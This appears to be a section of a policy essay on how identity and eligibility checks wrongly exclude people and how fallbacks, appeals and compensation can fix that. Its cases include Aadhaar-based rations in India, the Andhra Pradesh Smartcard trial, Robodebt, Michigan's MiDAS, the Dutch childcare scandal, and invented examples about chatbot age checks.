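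In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), heard by the Supreme Court of India, UIDAI put Aadhaar's biometric accuracy at 99.76%, and the petitioners argued on the same basis. The majority, in an opinion written by Sikri, reasoned that shelving Aadhaar would harm the 99.76% to prevent a 0.232% failure that could be remedied anyway. They called the exclusion argument an "unproven plea" and said the answer was to "plug the loopholes" by finding out why people failed authentication and identifying them in some other way. They also recorded the Attorney General's assurance that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication failed.

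These passages contain two different budgets. The judges accepted the system on the basis that 0.232% would fail, or about 2.8 million people out of 1.2 billion. They also ruled that nobody entitled to a benefit should be denied it because of such a failure, which is a budget of zero. Neither budget came with a way of measuring it or a consequence for exceeding it. The Quint pointed out that the failure rates in UIDAI's own figures were far higher than 0.232%, and that the gap needed explaining even if many of those people succeeded later. The majority's remedy depended on finding the causes of failure, yet in July 2020 UIDAI told the auditors that it hadn't analysed them.

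Every system makes errors, so an error budget exists whether or not anyone writes it down. If it is unwritten, the only limit is how many errors the operator will tolerate. Writing it down lets a refused family's lawyer hold the state to a specific number.

Chandrachud's dissent has an answer to that. If the state had offered other ways to prove identity from the start, as he thought it should, it would not have needed to tolerate the failures of one compulsory method. An error budget can't settle whether a check should be compulsory, and officials could easily use a published limit to make a bad check look respectable. They might also grow comfortable with the number, so the limit should fall over time and should never be a defence against an individual claim. The 50,000th adult whom a chatbot wrongly restricts has the same right to have the error corrected as the first, even though the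 company is still within its limit of 90,000.

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything, but makes exceptions of pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Food for a poor household should be an exception too. A ration scheme can sensibly budget for how many customers' fingerprints will fail, so that it knows how many it will need to serve another way, but its limit on customers who go home without their food should be zero. No sample can prove that a scheme has reached zero, so every case discovered has to trigger delivery of the missing grain and an inquiry into the cause.

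## What should happen when the check fails

To avoid sending anyone home without grain, a ration scheme needs a fallback, which is a way for its shops to serve customers whose fingerprints don't scan. When a check fails or someone can't complete it, a system can refuse the person, let them through and review the case later, give them a reduced service, try a second method, or let a named member of staff override the result. Many systems combine these, for example by trying a second method before refusing.

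### The choices and how people abuse them

Refusing the request is the simplest response. Staff have no discretion to trade for bribes, and impostors get nothing. Refusal makes sense when wrongly approving a single request could do irreversible harm, as with a request for help building a weapon. But all the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the person refused, and a government can come to treat refusals as savings. IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* describes a drive that the state of Odisha began in August 2024, supposedly to remove more than 5 million fake ration cards. Cardholders had to verify their identity again electronically, and the state "temporarily suspended" rice for over 2 million eligible people who had not done so.

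Odisha could have kept giving those 2 million people rice and checked them afterwards. This helps anyone with a genuine claim and a faulty record, because the family doesn't have to wait for food while the office reviews the case. But an impostor could collect rice until the review, or a dealer could enter an exception for a customer who never came and keep her grain.

Home visits can catch that dealer. If he invents ten such customers a month and an inspector has a 10% chance of visiting each recorded exception, the chance that the inspector visits at least one invented customer is 65% in the first month (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 96% over three months. Checking afterwards works for rations because the family stays in the village and a month's grain has a modest, known cost. It would not work for a dangerous request to an AI model, because the harm may be done before a reviewer reads it.

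A reduced service gives people something while a failed check is being resolved. Indian households that haven't authenticated can still buy cooking gas at the market price, which helps those who can afford it. An operator can abuse this arrangement by leaving people on the reduced service indefinitely, since they complain less than people who get no service.

A second method helps people who have trouble only with the first. According to UIDAI's 2018 figures, 6% of people had failed fingerprint checks and 8.54% had failed iris checks. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about 0.5% of people would fail both, or roughly 6 million Aadhaar holders. If the same people tended to fail both, the share could be as high as 6%. But a second method also lets impostors choose the easier one, so a system that accepts any of several methods is no stricter than the most lenient of them.

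A human override helps people whom no machine can handle, such as the pensioner in Maharashtra who had lost all his fingers. But officials can sell overrides, keep them for friends, or withhold them for fear of blame. Naming the official who can grant an override lets auditors know whom to question and customers know whom to ask for.

Each choice leaves traces in the records, both when people abuse it and when it isn't reaching those who need it.

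| When the check fails | Sign of abuse | Sign that it isn't helping |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Customers say staff reported a failed scan, but the central log shows a pass | Households fail once and never come back |
| Allow and review later | Recorded customers tell an inspector they received nothing | Unreviewed cases pile up, or a shop with many failures enters no exceptions |
| Reduced service | The operator records everyone in it as having chosen it | People stay in it for months |
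| Second method | Many customers' passwords go to one phone number | Many people fail the first method and never try the second |
| Named override | One official approves far more cases than colleagues with similar customers | An official sees many failures and approves nobody |

An office that worries only about fraud will investigate the official with the most overrides. The one with none may be doing more harm.

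### The Smartcard trial

Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, still allowed manual payments when it introduced biometric ones. In 2010 the state restarted a stalled Smartcard scheme in eight districts with about 19 million rural residents. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, arranged with the government for a lottery to decide the order in which sub-districts would join. Smartcards reached 112 sub-districts first and 45 others more than two years later. The researchers surveyed households in both groups in 2010 and 2012 and compared the payments people reported receiving with official records.

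The cards delivered pensions, and wages from the rural employment scheme, which guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Workers had collected their wages at a post office, and many handed their passbooks to the official who ran the worksite. That official could report work nobody had done and pocket the wages. Under the new system, a woman living in the village paid out the cash on a bank's behalf. The customer put her card into a machine and scanned one of her ten fingers, selected at random. The machine compared the scan with the stored prints and printed a receipt.

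The state switched a village to the new system only when at least 40% of a programme's beneficiaries there had enrolled and received cards. After that, the same woman paid everyone, including people without a card, who proved their identity in the old way and were paid from a paper list. Cardholders could also get paid when the reader broke down or their prints didn't match, according to *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014), an earlier version of the study.

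After two years, only about half of the payments in the Smartcard areas went to people with cards. Even so, workers spent 22 fewer minutes (20%) collecting each payment and got their money six to ten days sooner. Leakage from the employment scheme fell by an estimated 12.7 percentage points, or 41%, and leakage from pensions by 2.8 points, or 47%. The share of households with work from the scheme rose by 7 points, from 42%. The researchers think that officials who could no longer claim wages in other people's names gave those people real work instead.

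Muralidharan and colleagues looked for a group that the change had hurt and found none. At every point in the distribution, from the households that received least to those that received most, households in Smartcard areas did at least as well as those in the other areas. Some individuals could still have lost, because other people's gains would hide their losses in this comparison.

In the villages that had switched, people without cards collected their wages as quickly as people with cards, but leakage fell only among people with cards. Cards weren't assigned by lottery, so this comparison is weaker than the main results. It suggests that the manual route kept genuine workers paid but probably also let officials go on collecting money for workers who didn't exist. The researchers at first saw this route as a loophole, but later concluded that the state may have been wise to accept some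 leakage to exclude fewer people.

Jharkhand's fingerprint check, without an effective override, left more people with no grain and didn't reduce leakage. Andhra Pradesh's manual route can't explain the whole difference between the two states. Andhra Pradesh also moved the place of payment into the village, and senior officials spent a great deal of time on the project. Much of the theft there involved wages claimed in other people's names, which a fingerprint check can prevent, whereas dealers in Jharkhand mostly gave real customers too little grain. No one has tested the manual route on its own in a randomised trial. It explains why Andhra Pradesh did so little harm better than it explains why the state stopped so much theft.

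The state nearly scrapped the scheme in 2013 after local officials, whose illicit income the cards had cut, kept passing on stories of beneficiaries in difficulty. A research survey helped save it by showing that 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners who had experienced the cards preferred them to the old system. The stories had some basis, since 60% of the workers feared that the reader would fail when they went to collect their payments. But people who profit from a weak check have reason to exaggerate how many people a strict one hurts, so a government needs a representative survey to judge the harm.

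A check with no fallback can also fail politically. Muralidharan and colleagues recount that the national government's pilot of Aadhaar-linked cooking gas subsidies stopped payments to everyone without a linked account. Spending fell sharply because many of the unlinked accounts were fake, but public outcry led the government to shelve the pilot.

### What made the manual route usable

With the paper list, a worker could still get paid if she had no card, her fingerprints were worn or the reader was broken, because the list didn't depend on any of these. A fallback that uses the same record as the main check will often fail for the same people.

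It was also available where the refusal happened, from the same woman on the same day. In the Rajasthan survey that Muralidharan and colleagues cite, 70% of people who were refused rations because authentication failed had to come back the next day, sometimes with a relative. A labourer can lose a day's wage by making a second trip, so a fallback in a distant office may cost her more than the grain is worth.

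Finally, the bank lost no money by recording manual payments, because it earned a 2% commission on every payment in a village that had switched, with or without a card. Jharkhand instead made dealers bear the cost of serving anyone without a scan. A cap on overrides would have a similar effect. If a shop with 300 families could override the check for only 2% of them each month, the dealer could serve six families whose checks failed but would have to turn away a seventh.

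### India's fallbacks on paper and at the counter

Ration customers whose fingerprints fail are supposed to be able to use a one-time password sent to their phone. Muralidharan and colleagues report that few of them have a phone that is always available and correctly linked to their Aadhaar record. If the record has the wrong number, the password doesn't reach the customer, so another mistake in the same database can make the fallback fail.

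Iris scans have a similar weakness. In June 2026 the newspaper Punjabi Jagran reported that the food department in Sonipat, a district of Haryana, had introduced them at all 471 of its ration shops, mainly for older people and labourers whose fingerprints don't match. But anyone who has had a lens implanted since enrolling in Aadhaar may fail the iris scan too, and must update their biometrics at an Aadhaar centre, rather than at the shop, before they can collect rations that way. Lens implants are used to treat cataracts, which are most common in old age, so some of the people the scanners were introduced for will fail both checks.

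Manual overrides and the exception registers that UIDAI promised in 2018 need no matching record. Jharkhand's override didn't work, but Andhra Pradesh has done better. Muralidharan and colleagues describe officials there taking fingerprints on paper for the employment scheme and authorising village revenue officers, who are local state officials, to approve transactions when the technology failed. In a 2018–19 survey of 556 beneficiaries in the state's Krishna district, 2% said they had lost rations because of a technical failure, and the surveyors reported that officials resolved these problems quickly. During the changeover, 5% of pensions stopped temporarily.

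Krishna is the richest district in Andhra Pradesh, so its results may make the system look better than it is elsewhere in the state. Bandaveedhi, the village where officials couldn't override a broken machine, is also in Andhra Pradesh, so a state's rules are a poor guide to what happens at a particular shop.

The newest promise is a notification that the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued on 14 October 2026, which the Hindi newspapers Patrika and Amar Ujala reported two days later. According to Patrika, if a biometric check fails, the official must immediately look at other documents, and nobody may lose a benefit merely because of a machine error. People without an Aadhaar number can enrol with papers such as a voter card, ration card, driving licence or bank passbook. The ministry also promised staff training and a prompt inquiry into any complaint of wrongful refusal.

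The notification's best feature is its requirement to look at other documents straight away, which makes the fallback available where the refusal happens. But a different ministry runs the ration system, so the notification may not reach ration shops. UIDAI's similar assurances in 2018 didn't stop people from losing benefits. A survey at the counter a year from now would be a better guide to whether the notification works than its wording.

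The Supreme Court has gone further for disabled people. On 30 April 2025 it ruled on the digital identity checks, known as "know your customer" or KYC, that people must pass to get services such as bank accounts and phone connections. The case was brought by people who couldn't blink or line up their faces for a camera. According to *Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025), the designers of the checks had not taken disabled users into account.

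The Supreme Court of India (2025) held that the right to digital access is part of the constitutional right to life, and issued 20 directions. The Reserve Bank, which regulates India's banks, must tell companies to accept alternatives to blinking as proof that a live person is in front of the camera. Companies must accept an image of a thumbprint, and a paper-based process must remain available. People who have passed the check with one company must be able to authorise it to share the result with others, which would spare them from repeating the check at each bank. Blind people must help to test new apps. Most importantly for exclusion errors, a designated human officer must be able to override automated rejections case by case.

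That override covers only rejections caused by accessibility problems, so a man whose name a clerk misspelt can't rely on it. The judges set no deadlines in the directions and closed the case, leaving the Reserve Bank to monitor compliance. They ordered regular accessibility audits, which can establish that an app works with a screen reader. But they didn't ask anyone to count how many disabled customers still get refused, and without that count no one can establish whether the officer with the override ever uses it.

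### Reduced service in AI products

AI companies have already adopted reduced service as a fallback, though on their own systems rather than public infrastructure. ChatGPT's teen version is one example. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes another: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The teen version restricts an adult in every conversation until she proves her age. The loss is small if she mostly wants help with spreadsheets, and larger if she is a novelist writing a violent scene.

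When a safeguard wrongly sends a request to a weaker model, only that request is affected, and the user can ask the next question as normal. For an easy question, the weaker model's answer may be just as good. Diversion hurts people with hard questions near a forbidden subject, such as a security engineer testing her own company's network. Suppose a safeguard wrongly diverts 1% of a typical user's requests and 30% of hers (both figures invented), and each of them makes 20 requests a day. The typical user has an 18% chance of having at least one request diverted that day, while the engineer can expect six diversions.

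Unlike a refusal, a weaker answer can also mislead. If the engineer doesn't know which model replied, she may take its failure to find a flaw as evidence that the network is safe. A company that uses this fallback should therefore tell the user whenever it switches models. This gives attackers a hint about what triggers the safeguard, but they can often work that out anyway by comparing answers.

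The two fallbacks also need to be lifted in different ways. One successful age check can be enough, because an adult remains an adult. But proof that someone is a security engineer doesn't make all her requests harmless, so a company that gives verified professionals fuller access still has to monitor how they use it.

### A fallback for the invented age check

In the running example, 270,000 adults are still in the restricted version of the chatbot after a week because they can't prove their age. Suppose the company adds a fallback that clears two thirds of them in every group.

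| | Stuck without the fallback | Stuck with it | Rate with it | Most the 0.1% limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worse-served tenth | 216,000 | 72,000 | 0.8% | 9,000 |
| Other adults | 54,000 | 18,000 | 0.02% | 81,000 |
| All adults | 270,000 | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90,000 |

The total is exactly at the limit, but the rate for the worse-served tenth of adults is eight times the limit. A real fallback would probably work less well for that group than for other adults. If it cleared 61% of that group and 90% of other adults, the total would still be about 90,000, but the group's rate would be 0.94%.

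The company should design the fallback around the adults who are hardest to clear. Many of them look young and have no passport or driving licence, so another face scan or document check would fail them again. A short video call with a trained employee could work, since the employee can ask about their work, schooling or children. An adult who has already proved her age could also vouch for someone else. Some older siblings would vouch for minors, so the company should limit how many people each adult can vouch for and look into anyone who repeatedly reaches the limit.

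The video call isn't very expensive. Suppose all 270,000 stuck adults ask for one, along with 900,000 of the 9 million flagged minors, and each call takes ten minutes. That comes to 195,000 hours, or about a year's work for 115 people. At $25 an hour, the calls would cost $4.9 million, about five cents for each of the chatbot's 100 million accounts.

The value of the fallback also depends on how many children get through it. If staff wrongly pass 5% of those 900,000 minors, the company lets in 45,000 children along with 180,000 wrongly blocked adults. If word spreads until half of the flagged minors try the fallback, and staff pass 20% of them, the company lets in 900,000 children and the same 180,000 adults. Under the invented weights used earlier, where letting in one minor does 0.3 times as much harm as leaving one adult stuck, the fallback is clearly worthwhile in the first case but does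 more harm than good in the second.

The company can't know beforehand which case it will face, so it should start by offering the call to a random sample of flagged accounts and later check the ages of some of the people it passed. It should judge its staff by whether their decisions were right, not by how few people they let through. Staff who lose a bonus for each child they pass will soon start refusing young-looking adults, the people the call is meant to help.

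## How wrong refusals are appealed and corrected

An adult who fails the selfie check, the document check and the video call is still entitled to the adult version of the chatbot. Her last resort is an appeal, in which someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews her case. But a legal right to appeal can correct very few errors, as happened in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, where governments used automated systems to find people who had supposedly received public money they weren't owed.

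### Three systems that made people prove their innocence

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services looked for overpaid benefits with an automated system that became known as Robodebt. The system took a person's pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year or another period given by her employer, and compared the result with what she had reported. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaged over the full year, her pay would have come to $500 a fortnight, and the system would have inferred that she had failed to report income while on benefits.

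Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year that didn't match tax records, and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the system's figure themselves. This was hard, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extracts from the official inquiry, because the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, while the system went back about five years. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference got a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department then took money from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

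According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

Newspapers were reporting plainly wrong debts by December 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the averaging method was unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, an interview with a minister, gives the inquiry's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging. The Department of Human Services corrected those individual debts but kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't cite them.

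Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in 2017 that the Robodebt scheme followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In one case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings before a judge could rule on the method. The government's own Solicitor-General then advised that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and the other case ended with a court declaration to that effect.

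Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using, and treated no reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state auditor examined the system the next year. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the auditor found fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals and that poor notices had kept people from appealing in time.

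The Dutch tax authority relied more on human officials. It used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for them to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Parents had to document their childcare costs, and officials could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros.

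Dutch parents appealed against demands to repay childcare benefits, but for years the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. It changed its position in October 2019, after journalists, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families had exposed how the tax authority treated parents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

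### The steps of an appeal

People need to know about a decision before they can appeal it. Robodebt letters went to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots responded. The time limit for appealing should therefore run from when the person learns of the decision, not from when a computer sends a message. Officials should notify people before removing them from a list, while they can still collect their benefits.

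A refusal notice needs to give a reason the person can act on. Notices from Australia's Robodebt scheme didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. A notice that says only "We could not confirm your age" is nearly as useless. California's law forbids a chatbot company to prompt a user to change the age on her phone, presumably because children would follow the same advice. If a forty-year-old's phone gives her birth year as 2012, the company can't tell her to correct it in the settings, but it could tell her which record it relied on and invite her to send other evidence. Revealing exactly what triggered a filter for dangerous requests would help attackers, so the notice should give the general category and a way to reach a reviewer.

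Interim relief lets a person keep access while someone reviews the dispute. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials generally stop recovering a debt while a person disputes it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has said it delays collection during a fraud appeal, but this delay didn't protect people who never learned they could appeal.

Whether to restore access during an appeal depends on how many of the people refused are entitled to it and how much the wait would harm them. In the sample of ration cards that Jharkhand cancelled, 187 belonged to real households and 26 were fake. If the state had kept supplying all of them during a review, it would have fed about seven real households for every fake card. In the invented age check, by contrast, 270,000 adults and as many as 9 million minors are still restricted after a week. If a tenth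 of each group appealed and got full access in the meantime, the company would admit up to 33 minors for every adult. It could instead restore some features immediately, such as longer sessions, and keep the limits on sexual and violent content until it decides the appeal.

The department running Robodebt could legally demand pay records from employers, whereas a former waitress might have had to ask a restaurant that had closed, so the burden of proof should have stayed with the department. An age check justifies asking more of the person appealing, because about 97% of the accounts still restricted after a week could belong to minors. But the company should accept any convincing evidence, such as a work history or a former teacher's word, because insisting on a passport would only repeat the check the person has already failed.

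A human reviewer needs the power to reverse the decision. The Dutch judges read the law as leaving them no choice, and a company support worker who can only run the age-check software again can't reverse a refusal either. Australia's tribunal members could cancel a debt but couldn't stop the department from using the same method on the next person.

Appeals need a deadline and a default outcome if the reviewer misses it. For a ration, a sensible deadline is before the next monthly distribution, and the family should get its grain if officials haven't decided by then. That limits the loss from a fake card to one month's grain. For the age check, automatic approval would reward children who flood the system with appeals, so a late decision should cost the company money instead.

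After a successful appeal, someone has to correct the original record and every copy of it. Bar and Bench's opinion article *India's AI Mission has ₹10,371.92 crore but zero money for victims* describes Dhuli Chand, a 102-year-old in Haryana whose pension stopped in March 2022 because the state's family database recorded him as dead. He got his pension back after riding through the city of Rohtak in a wedding chariot that September to show that he was alive. But if the pension office had corrected only its own file, the next department to check the family database would still have seen him listed as dead.

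Shared infrastructure can make correction easier, because a single correction reaches every service that consults the same live record. If services keep their own copies, the operator should have to log which services received the wrong entry, send them the correction, and confirm that they have applied it. Someone wrongly recorded as dead shouldn't have to prove to each office separately that they are alive.

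Chand was never compensated for the six months he went without a pension, according to an article in Bar and Bench. The article notes that the Supreme Court of India held in 1983, in a case about a man wrongly kept in jail, that courts can award compensation when the state violates a fundamental right. A pensioner would probably have to go to court to rely on that ruling.

Unemployment claimants wrongly accused by Michigan's automated system waited more than eight years for a court-approved settlement of their 2015 lawsuit. Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced the settlement, and a court approved it in January 2024. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that it provides $20 million for about 3,000 people, who would get back more than the agency had falsely claimed from them. Michigan Public (2022) reports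 that only people whose money the state had first taken after a certain date qualified, so many others got nothing.

Australia's latest robodebt settlement, which a judge approved in June 2026, provides $475 million in compensation. Recipients who paid unlawful debts that proved to be wrong or too high can take a fixed $1,750 without further proof. People who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can get $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone with a larger claim can submit evidence. Services Australia expects to start paying those claims in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). The fixed payment is a good model for AI checks too, since few people would gather evidence to claim compensation for a few weeks of restricted access to a chatbot.

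### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

In the running example, 270,000 adults are stuck in the restricted version. If 10% of them appeal and 90% of those win, the company learns of 24,300 errors. That is 0.027% of its 90 million adult users, which is below the 0.1% limit in the invented error budget, but the true rate is 0.3%, three times the limit.

The company can also misjudge whom its check fails if it relies on appeals. If people in the worse-served tenth of adults, many of whom have no documents, appeal wrong refusals less often than others do, the appeals will understate their share of those refusals.

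| | Stuck adults | Share who appeal | Appeals | Appeals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worse-served tenth | 216,000 | 5% | 10,800 | 9,720 |
| Other adults | 54,000 | 30% | 16,200 | 14,580 |
| All adults | 270,000 | 10% | 27,000 | 24,300 |

The worse-served tenth accounts for four fifths of the stuck adults but only two fifths of the successful appeals. A company that used appeals to decide what to repair would start with the wrong group.

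Children's appeals would make the figures even more misleading. If 90,000 minors also appealed and all lost, the company could truthfully announce that 79% of appeals had failed, and a regulator might take that as a sign that the check was accurate.

In Michigan, the agency reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that nobody had challenged and reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70% (WKAR, 2017). So most of the people who didn't appeal had been wrongly accused of fraud. Some of them may still have been overpaid by mistake, since a reversal shows only that the fraud finding didn't stand.

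The best-known figure for MiDAS, that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, comes from an early batch of cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency reversed 47.5% in a later batch (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The 70% figure is a better guide because it covers many more cases, although it leaves out people who appealed.

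Robodebt appeals show a similar undercount of errors. The tribunal rejected income averaging in 424 cases, about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt.

People who struggle with paperwork are probably the least likely to complain, though the evidence for this is thinner. One hint comes from the new Australian settlement, which people had to register for. Only about 34.4% did, despite wide publicity. Beach didn't treat this as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and thought it plausible that many group members had trouble dealing with officials of any kind. Some who didn't register wouldn't have qualified for money anyway.

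### Remedies that need no complaint

Michigan's review corrected about 44,000 findings without waiting for anyone to object. In 2020, Australia's government also decided to refund or cancel debts based on income averaging. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, according to the Royal Commission. Both governments acted only after lawsuits and public criticism, but the method is simple. Once an appeal reveals a faulty rule or batch of data, the operator should search for every other case with the same fault.

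Such a duty would have mattered in March 2017, when the tribunal explained what was wrong with averaging. The department could have searched its own records for debts based on averaging, but Robodebt ran for another 32 months. The Royal Commission recommended that the new tribunal publish important first-level decisions, which would make a single ruling harder to conceal. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. By checking a random sample of refusals, an auditor can find wrongly refused people who never complained.

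Class actions help where each person's loss is too small to justify a lawyer, but some of their rules can again leave out people who don't come forward. Australia's 2021 settlement paid people without making them register, while the 2026 one required registration. Beach accepted this requirement because the new scheme was more complex. If an operator of shared infrastructure already knows whom it refused, it should pay those people directly where it can.

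### Where people can complain now

India's National Food Security Act gives ration customers the most developed remedies. Each state must appoint district officers to hear complaints, and people can appeal their decisions to a state food commission. A family that doesn't get its grain is entitled to a cash allowance, and the commission can fine officials up to 5,000 rupees for ignoring a district officer's recommendation. But district officers have no control over Aadhaar records, so a widow who gets this month's rice by complaining may fail the same fingerprint check next month.

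The data protection law that will govern parental consent has a separate complaints process. A user must first complain to the company, which has up to 90 days to respond, and can then go to the Data Protection Board. The Board can fine a company for breaking the law, but the money goes to the government. An over-cautious company that turns away a child whose mother consented may not have broken any rule. The main rights under this law take effect in May 2027.

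For AI systems in general, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommend complaint channels that are easy to find, safe to use and available in several formats. They recommend that companies analyse complaints to improve their products, but that complaints be kept separate from the proposed national database of AI incidents, which policymakers would use to learn what harm AI causes. Companies could therefore receive many complaints about wrongful refusals that never appear in the national figures. A regulator could avoid this by requiring companies to report complaint totals.

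Chaudhary (2026) argues in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* that India needs a right to human decision-making. The EU's general data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions, and India's law has no equivalent. Chaudhary wants people to be able to contest an automated outcome before it takes effect. That would suit cancelled ration cards and pensions well, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot's safety filter, which has to act before the answer appears.

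The EU's Digital Services Act has the strongest outside review of decisions by online platforms. If a platform removes a user's post or account, the user can complain to the platform and then go to a certified dispute body, which normally has to decide within 90 days. The user pays little or nothing. The European Commission has reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. Those cases came from people persistent enough to use the service, so the rate can't be applied to everyone a platform blocks. The bodies' decisions aren't binding, and the rules probably don't cover private conversations with a chatbot because nobody publishes them.

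The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including some that help decide on public benefits, can ask the organisation using the system what part it played in the decision. The Act as passed set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to as late as 2 December 2027. The right is of little use until those rules apply, and it entitles people only to an explanation, so they still need somewhere to appeal.

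| Route | Who can use it | What it can deliver | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, ration complaints | Households denied grain | Grain or a cash allowance; a small fine for the official | In force |
| India, Data Protection Board | People whose data rights a company breaches | A fine paid to the government | Main rights start May 2027 |
| India, AI guidelines | People harmed by AI systems | Whatever the company offers | Recommendation |
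| EU, Digital Services Act | Users of online platforms | A non-binding outside decision | In force |
| EU, AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain high-risk systems | An explanation | August 2026 in the original Act; delay of the high-risk rules proposed |

### When each party points to another

A Californian whose phone reports the wrong age may struggle to find anyone who will take responsibility for the mistake. The chatbot company may correctly say that it relied in good faith on the phone's age signal, in which case the law protects it. The phone's maker may correctly say that it passed on the birth year someone typed. The legislature wrote the rule but doesn't handle individual complaints.

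Responsibility can also get lost within a single government. In Australia, the Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. Human Services should have passed on the tribunal's important rulings but largely didn't. Social Services took little interest until mid-2018. It then received draft legal advice that income averaging was unlawful, but never had the advice finalised.

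The Indian committee proposes graded liability, under which a party's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and how careful it was. It also asked the government to clarify the duties of developers, companies using AI and end users. Bar and Bench objects that the guidelines don't explain how the state itself would answer for errors, which is a serious gap when the state owns the infrastructure.

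Graded liability is better for deciding who pays a fine than for helping the person refused. If every party has been careful, none may be liable, and that person still can't use the service. The committee also noted a central bank panel's proposal for leniency towards one-off errors by financial firms. Nearly every wrongful refusal looks like a one-off to the company that made it, especially if few people appeal.

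A better rule would separate restoring access from deciding who was at fault. Whoever turns a person away should have to take her complaint, restore her access if she is entitled to it, and pursue the other parties, without requiring her to prove fault. The company that refused her is the one she can identify, and it usually has contracts or technical contacts with the rest. It should also be able to recover its costs from whoever caused the error. Otherwise small firms would behave like the ration dealers in Jharkhand, who had good reason to turn customers away once they had to serve them from their own stock.

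The operator of the shared system should have its own duty to investigate errors that services report, correct the source and inform everyone who copied it. A government that orders people to use the system should also have to answer for that order. Jharkhand's chief secretary made the decision to cancel Santoshi Kumari's ration card when she announced that every unlinked card would become void. Chaudhary instead writes that no official signed off on the cancellation in the traditional sense, and that a biometric system flagged a mismatch.

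### Do appeals mostly help abusers?

Appeals take time and staff, and some people who appeal are cheating. Suppose each appeal against the hypothetical age check takes half an hour of work at $25 an hour. Appeals from the 27,000 adults would cost the company about $340,000. If 900,000 minors also appealed, the total would be about $11.6 million.

An abuser can gain from an appeal by using the service while the case is pending or by persuading the reviewer to make a mistake. A child who stays in the restricted version of a service during the appeal gains nothing from delay, so the company mainly has to worry about wrong decisions. Granting access during an appeal is riskier in welfare, where a cheat could collect money until the case is decided. A short deadline for decisions limits that risk and also helps honest claimants, so it is better than abolishing appeals.

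The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows the cost of saving on staff. The government deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and sent 20,000 notices a week where staff had once reviewed 20,000 files a year. Ministers expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost of Robodebt at more than $2.4 billion. Most of that appears to be refunded or cancelled debts that the government never had a right to collect. The two settlements account for about $660 million more.

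The more serious objection to appeals is that they are slow. Carney's first ruling came within six months of the full launch of Robodebt's online system, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years afterwards. The Dutch courts took even longer to change their approach. Appeals are too slow to be the main protection when a faulty check refuses large numbers of people. They are still useful as a warning, provided that someone outside the operator sees the results and can order the operator to stop using the check.
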